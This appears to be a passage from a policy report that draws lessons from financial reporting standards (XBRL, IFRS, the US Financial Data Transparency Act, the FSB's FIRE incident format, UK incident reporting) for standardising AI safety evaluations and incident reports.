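Bhattacharya and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing large professional investors with small ones. They drew their sample from a database of trades by 982 institutions and examined reactions to annual reports from before and after the mandate. Small institutions increased their trading around the reports more than large ones did, responded faster, and became better at picking shares. They gained most when the reports were complex.

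The study could have picked up some other change that helped small institutions at the same time. To check, the researchers repeated their tests around earnings announcements, where XBRL should have made little difference, and report that their conclusions held. This makes their explanation more convincing but does not rule out every alternative.

The two studies are compatible, because a small investment firm may have had an analyst who could write a program to read the files, while a retired teacher with a few shares probably could not. A common format for AI safety reports would likely help evaluators, insurers and large customers first. A regulator that wanted hospitals or members of the public to benefit would also have to provide a free website that compared the reports.

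XBRL may also have changed what companies disclosed. Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that companies put more figures in their footnotes once they had to tag the footnotes in detail. An earlier draft, Blankespoor (2012), stresses that the duty to disclose had not changed. This is evidence against the fear that companies will disclose only what a form requires. But the extra figures may have made reports harder to read. *Reporting Technologies and Textual Readability* found that the first adopters' annual reports became less readable, mainly at smaller companies and those with more quantitative disclosures.

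Investors seem to have expected the mandate to be worth its cost. *What do the markets say?* (2018) found that American share prices rose on news of steps towards the mandate, relative to the level predicted from prices in countries without one. This is weaker evidence than the studies of how investors used the data, because it measures their expectations.

### The same accounting rules in different countries

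International accounting standards are a better test of whether common measurement rules work. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body based in London, writes the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The European Union has required its listed companies to use them for group accounts since 2005, and many other countries have done the same. Public authorities make the board's standards binding, and the EU decides whether to adopt each new one.

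A 2008 study by Holger Daske, Luzi Hail, Christian Leuz and Rodrigo Verdi examined the effects on more than 3,000 companies in 26 countries that had to adopt IFRS. On average, the companies' shares became easier to trade around the time the rules came in, with most measures of this improving by about 3% to 6%. Companies could also raise money more cheaply, and their shares were worth more relative to their assets, but the researchers found these two effects only when they allowed for investors reacting before the official start date.

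These averages combine very different results from countries that adopted the same rules. The benefits appeared only where the legal system enforced the rules strongly and companies had their own reasons to be open, such as needing to attract outside investors.

The improvement was also greatest among companies that had switched to IFRS voluntarily before it was required, which makes it harder to credit the mandate. These companies may have been unusually keen to inform investors, and they could have gained from other reforms or from having more companies to compare themselves with once everyone used IFRS.

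In a 2013 paper on enforcement, Hans Christensen, Hail and Leuz found that, within the EU, trading clearly improved only in five countries that had strengthened their supervision of company accounts at about the same time as they adopted IFRS. Other EU countries, including some with good legal systems, saw little change. The common standards may still have helped supervisors, but on their own they apparently brought investors little benefit.

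Companies can also adopt a standard in name only. In another 2013 paper, Daske and colleagues compared companies that made serious changes to their reporting when they chose international standards with companies that mostly adopted the label. Only the serious adopters could raise money more cheaply and had shares that were easier to trade.

The EU could repeat this experience with AI incidents. Most reports under Article 73 of the AI Act will go to national authorities, some of which will have more staff and be more willing to ask difficult questions than others. If 27 authorities used the same form but only five checked the answers, the reports would look comparable, but incident counts in the other 22 countries might be low only because companies had reported a smaller share of their incidents.

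### Nine agencies and one set of data standards

Accounting standards and XBRL did not give American financial regulators a common format for all the reports they collect. A bank might identify itself with one code in a report to the Federal Reserve and another in a report to the SEC. Congress tried to fix this with the Financial Data Transparency Act, which became law on 23 December 2022.

The Act orders nine agencies to agree on joint data standards, and then orders seven of them to adopt compatible standards for certain reports, as far as feasible. These instructions are much stronger than those in the bills to align cybersecurity reporting, which would have produced only advice. The Act mostly deals with how companies submit information they already have to report.

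The agencies published the joint rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 25 June, about 18 months after the legal deadline. It covers simple things that many reports have in common:

- a 20-character code for each company or other legal entity, called the Legal Entity Identifier
- codes for types of financial product
- standard formats for dates, currencies, countries and American states
- general requirements for file formats

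The company identifier is a small common element, but it lets a computer match a company's records even when another company has a similar name or the company changes its name after a merger. The last two characters are a check on the others, so software can catch most typing errors. AI models have no equivalent. If each version of Larkfield-2 had a permanent code, reports from Larkfield, a hospital and an insurer could all refer to the same version, even if each wrote the model's name differently.

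The rule requires formats that, as far as practicable, are searchable, machine-readable and free to use, with a schema that defines what the data mean, but it doesn't make every agency use XBRL. Under the federal definition of "machine-readable" that the agencies cite, a computer must be able to process the data "while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". This is considerably more demanding than asking a developer for a file that a computer can open. Congress could use the same wording in the FRONTIER Act, which now calls only for summaries in a machine-readable format.

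The agencies had more trouble with product codes. They had proposed the Financial Instrument Global Identifier for shares, bonds and similar products but dropped it from the final rule, so a law ordering them to agree did not produce agreement on every field. Mayer Brown's *US Regulators Finalize Data Standards to Implement the Financial Data Transparency Act* (2026) counts more than 150 distinct comments on the proposal, from standards organisations, companies, academics and others.

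The law has not yet changed any company's reports. The joint rule took effect on 1 October 2026, but the SEC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026) says that reporting requirements will stay the same until individual agencies act. The agencies' own standards must take effect within two years of the joint rule, around June 2028, five and a half years after Congress passed the law. Agencies can tailor the joint standards, adopt others, and ask less of smaller organisations.

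Cities and states that borrow money by selling bonds have pressed for such flexibility. *SEC establishes joint data standards as required under FDTA* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that a representative of government finance officers was "pleasantly surprised" that the joint rule contained no mandates. In September, *SEC's Sanchez signals flexibility, phase-in options for FDTA rules* (Devitt, 2026) reported that the final standards for these borrowers were still years away and likely to suit their market. A small town has a fair complaint if it must buy new software to report the same debts. But if every group of borrowers gets its own version of the standards, investors will have many of the same problems as before.

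### FIRE and its first large adopter

The Financial Stability Board designed FIRE, its incident reporting format, to align regulators without a law behind it. Its drafters worked with companies and authorities for 18 months. They found that more than 80% of the information items needed little or moderate work to design, while the rest took several rounds of workshops. AI regulators could likewise agree on the easy fields early and spend most of their time on the few that cause disputes.

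The format has four groups of items, covering who is reporting and to whom, what happened, how much harm it did, and what caused it. A company fills them in across an initial report, intermediate updates and a final report, so it can say in the first few hours that a payment system is down and explain the cause weeks later. Phased reporting would suit AI laws with short deadlines, since a developer might know within 72 hours that an agent had damaged a live system but not why.

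FIRE also lets authorities track copies of reports. If a bank reports a failure to authority A and later to authority B, the second report includes the fact that A has already received one. If A forwards a report to authority C, the record shows who forwarded it. An AI archive would need something similar for the reports that the EU's AI Office passes on to national authorities.

The fund industry's trade association, ICI, thought the draft of FIRE gave regulators too much choice. ICI (2024) noted that more than half the draft's items were optional and warned that many of the problems caused by different national rules could remain, though it accepted that some choice was necessary. According to FSB (2025), the final version has fewer items, but about 45% are still optional, so ICI's objection still partly applies.

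A regulator that wants to align fully with FIRE must include all the essential items and add none of its own. The second condition is uncommon. It prevents the extra questions that tend to make forms diverge, but it also makes full adoption unattractive to a regulator with unusual responsibilities.

In one example of adoption, Britain's three main financial regulators announced a joint system for reporting serious operational incidents in March 2026. It starts on 18 March 2027. The FCA, which supervises the conduct of financial firms, explains in *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) that firms will report through one website even if two regulators need the information. The regulators now share a definition of an incident. The PRA, which is responsible for the safety of banks and insurers, confirms in *PS7/26* (2026) that they also changed questions on their forms to match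 FIRE more closely.

About 90% of the firms that the FCA regulates will use a short form. The law firm TLT counts 16 fields on it, including a severity rating from FIRE, and the FCA says ten of the form's questions are compulsory. The most important firms will use a longer form with up to 43 fields. FIRE has 48 essential items, so the British forms appear to follow it only in part, although the website may supply some items automatically.

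Respondents to the British consultation also agreed more on a standard format for incident reports than on when firms should file them. Almost 90% of the 60 who answered on format supported standardising it, while about 57% of 65 supported the proposed reporting thresholds. The common format was popular partly because it left open the harder question of when to report. The final thresholds still depend on each regulator's legal duties, and firms do not have to report near misses through the new system.

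Several firms also told the PRA that it had underestimated the cost, and some pointed out that a similar EU system had cost far more. The PRA kept its estimate because nobody had supplied new figures, but it cut the number of fields and replaced three reports with one that firms update.

| | US joint data standards | FIRE | British incident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Nine agencies, under an Act of Congress | An international body of financial authorities | Three regulators |
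| What is common | Identifiers, dates, codes and general rules for files | Up to 87 items about an incident | Definition, forms, website and most deadlines |
| What can still differ | Each agency's version of the standards | Which items authorities use, when firms report and how soon | Thresholds for reporting |
| When firms must use it | After each agency adopts its own rule | Only if an authority requires it | From 18 March 2027 |

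Britain's regulators went furthest because they already had power over the same firms and could build one website. Their example is encouraging for national AI regulators with overlapping duties. It is weaker evidence that Britain, the EU and the United States could agree on one form, since the FCA judged it inappropriate to copy the EU's financial rules exactly. The Financial Stability Board plans a workshop in 2027 to review how FIRE has worked, when firms will have only just begun using the British forms.

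### What AI could copy from finance

Congress could copy the FASB arrangement fairly directly. A federal office could recognise a private board's standards for AI evaluations, keep the right to reject them, and fund the board with a compulsory fee. If the board cost $30 million a year and six developers paid equal shares, each would pay $5 million.

An AI board would find it harder to stay independent, however, because it would depend on a handful of developers for its money and many of its experts. Thousands of companies fund the FASB, so none of them pays much of its budget. A compulsory fee would stop a developer from withdrawing its money in protest, but the board would also need experts who don't hope to work for the companies whose tests they standardise, and there may not be many.

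AI developers in the United States also face no gatekeeper like the SEC, just as they face none like the FDA for drugs. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file accounts in the required form, and it can lose its stock exchange listing if it stops. Companies accept this because they want investors' money. For AI, government purchasing is again the closest substitute for such a gatekeeper.

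Accounts are also more believable because auditors check them and face consequences for doing it badly. Investors can sue an auditor over false accounts in share offering documents, and a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after its work for Enron. The auditors that AI developers agreed to hire under the White House Accord are not yet subject to a comparable body of law.

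Holding an auditor liable depends on having a standard to audit against. An auditor who approves accounts that break the FASB's rules has made an identifiable mistake. If Larkfield's auditor approves a hacking test with one attempt per problem, it is hard to identify a mistake, because no rule sets how many attempts a test needs. XBRL's early errors suggest that the auditor should check the data file as well as the report. Otherwise a score that is correct in the system card could be wrong in the regulator's database.

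The biggest difference is that accounts have a common unit, money. An accountant can add up revenue, debts and wages, and an exchange rate converts euros into dollars. Accountants still disagree about judgements such as how long an asset will last. If Larkfield buys computer chips for $600 million and expects them to last three years, it will usually record a cost of $200 million a year. If Norwick buys the same chips at the same price but expects them to last six years, it will record $100 million a year. But both companies have to explain their assumption, so an investor can put the two costs on the same basis with simple arithmetic.

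Unlike an amount of money in a foreign currency, Larkfield's 62% on one hacking test can't be converted into Norwick's score on another, let alone into a biological risk. A board for AI evaluations could make developers disclose how they ran their own tests. It could also require a few tests under fixed conditions, keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, so that at least some scores were comparable across companies.
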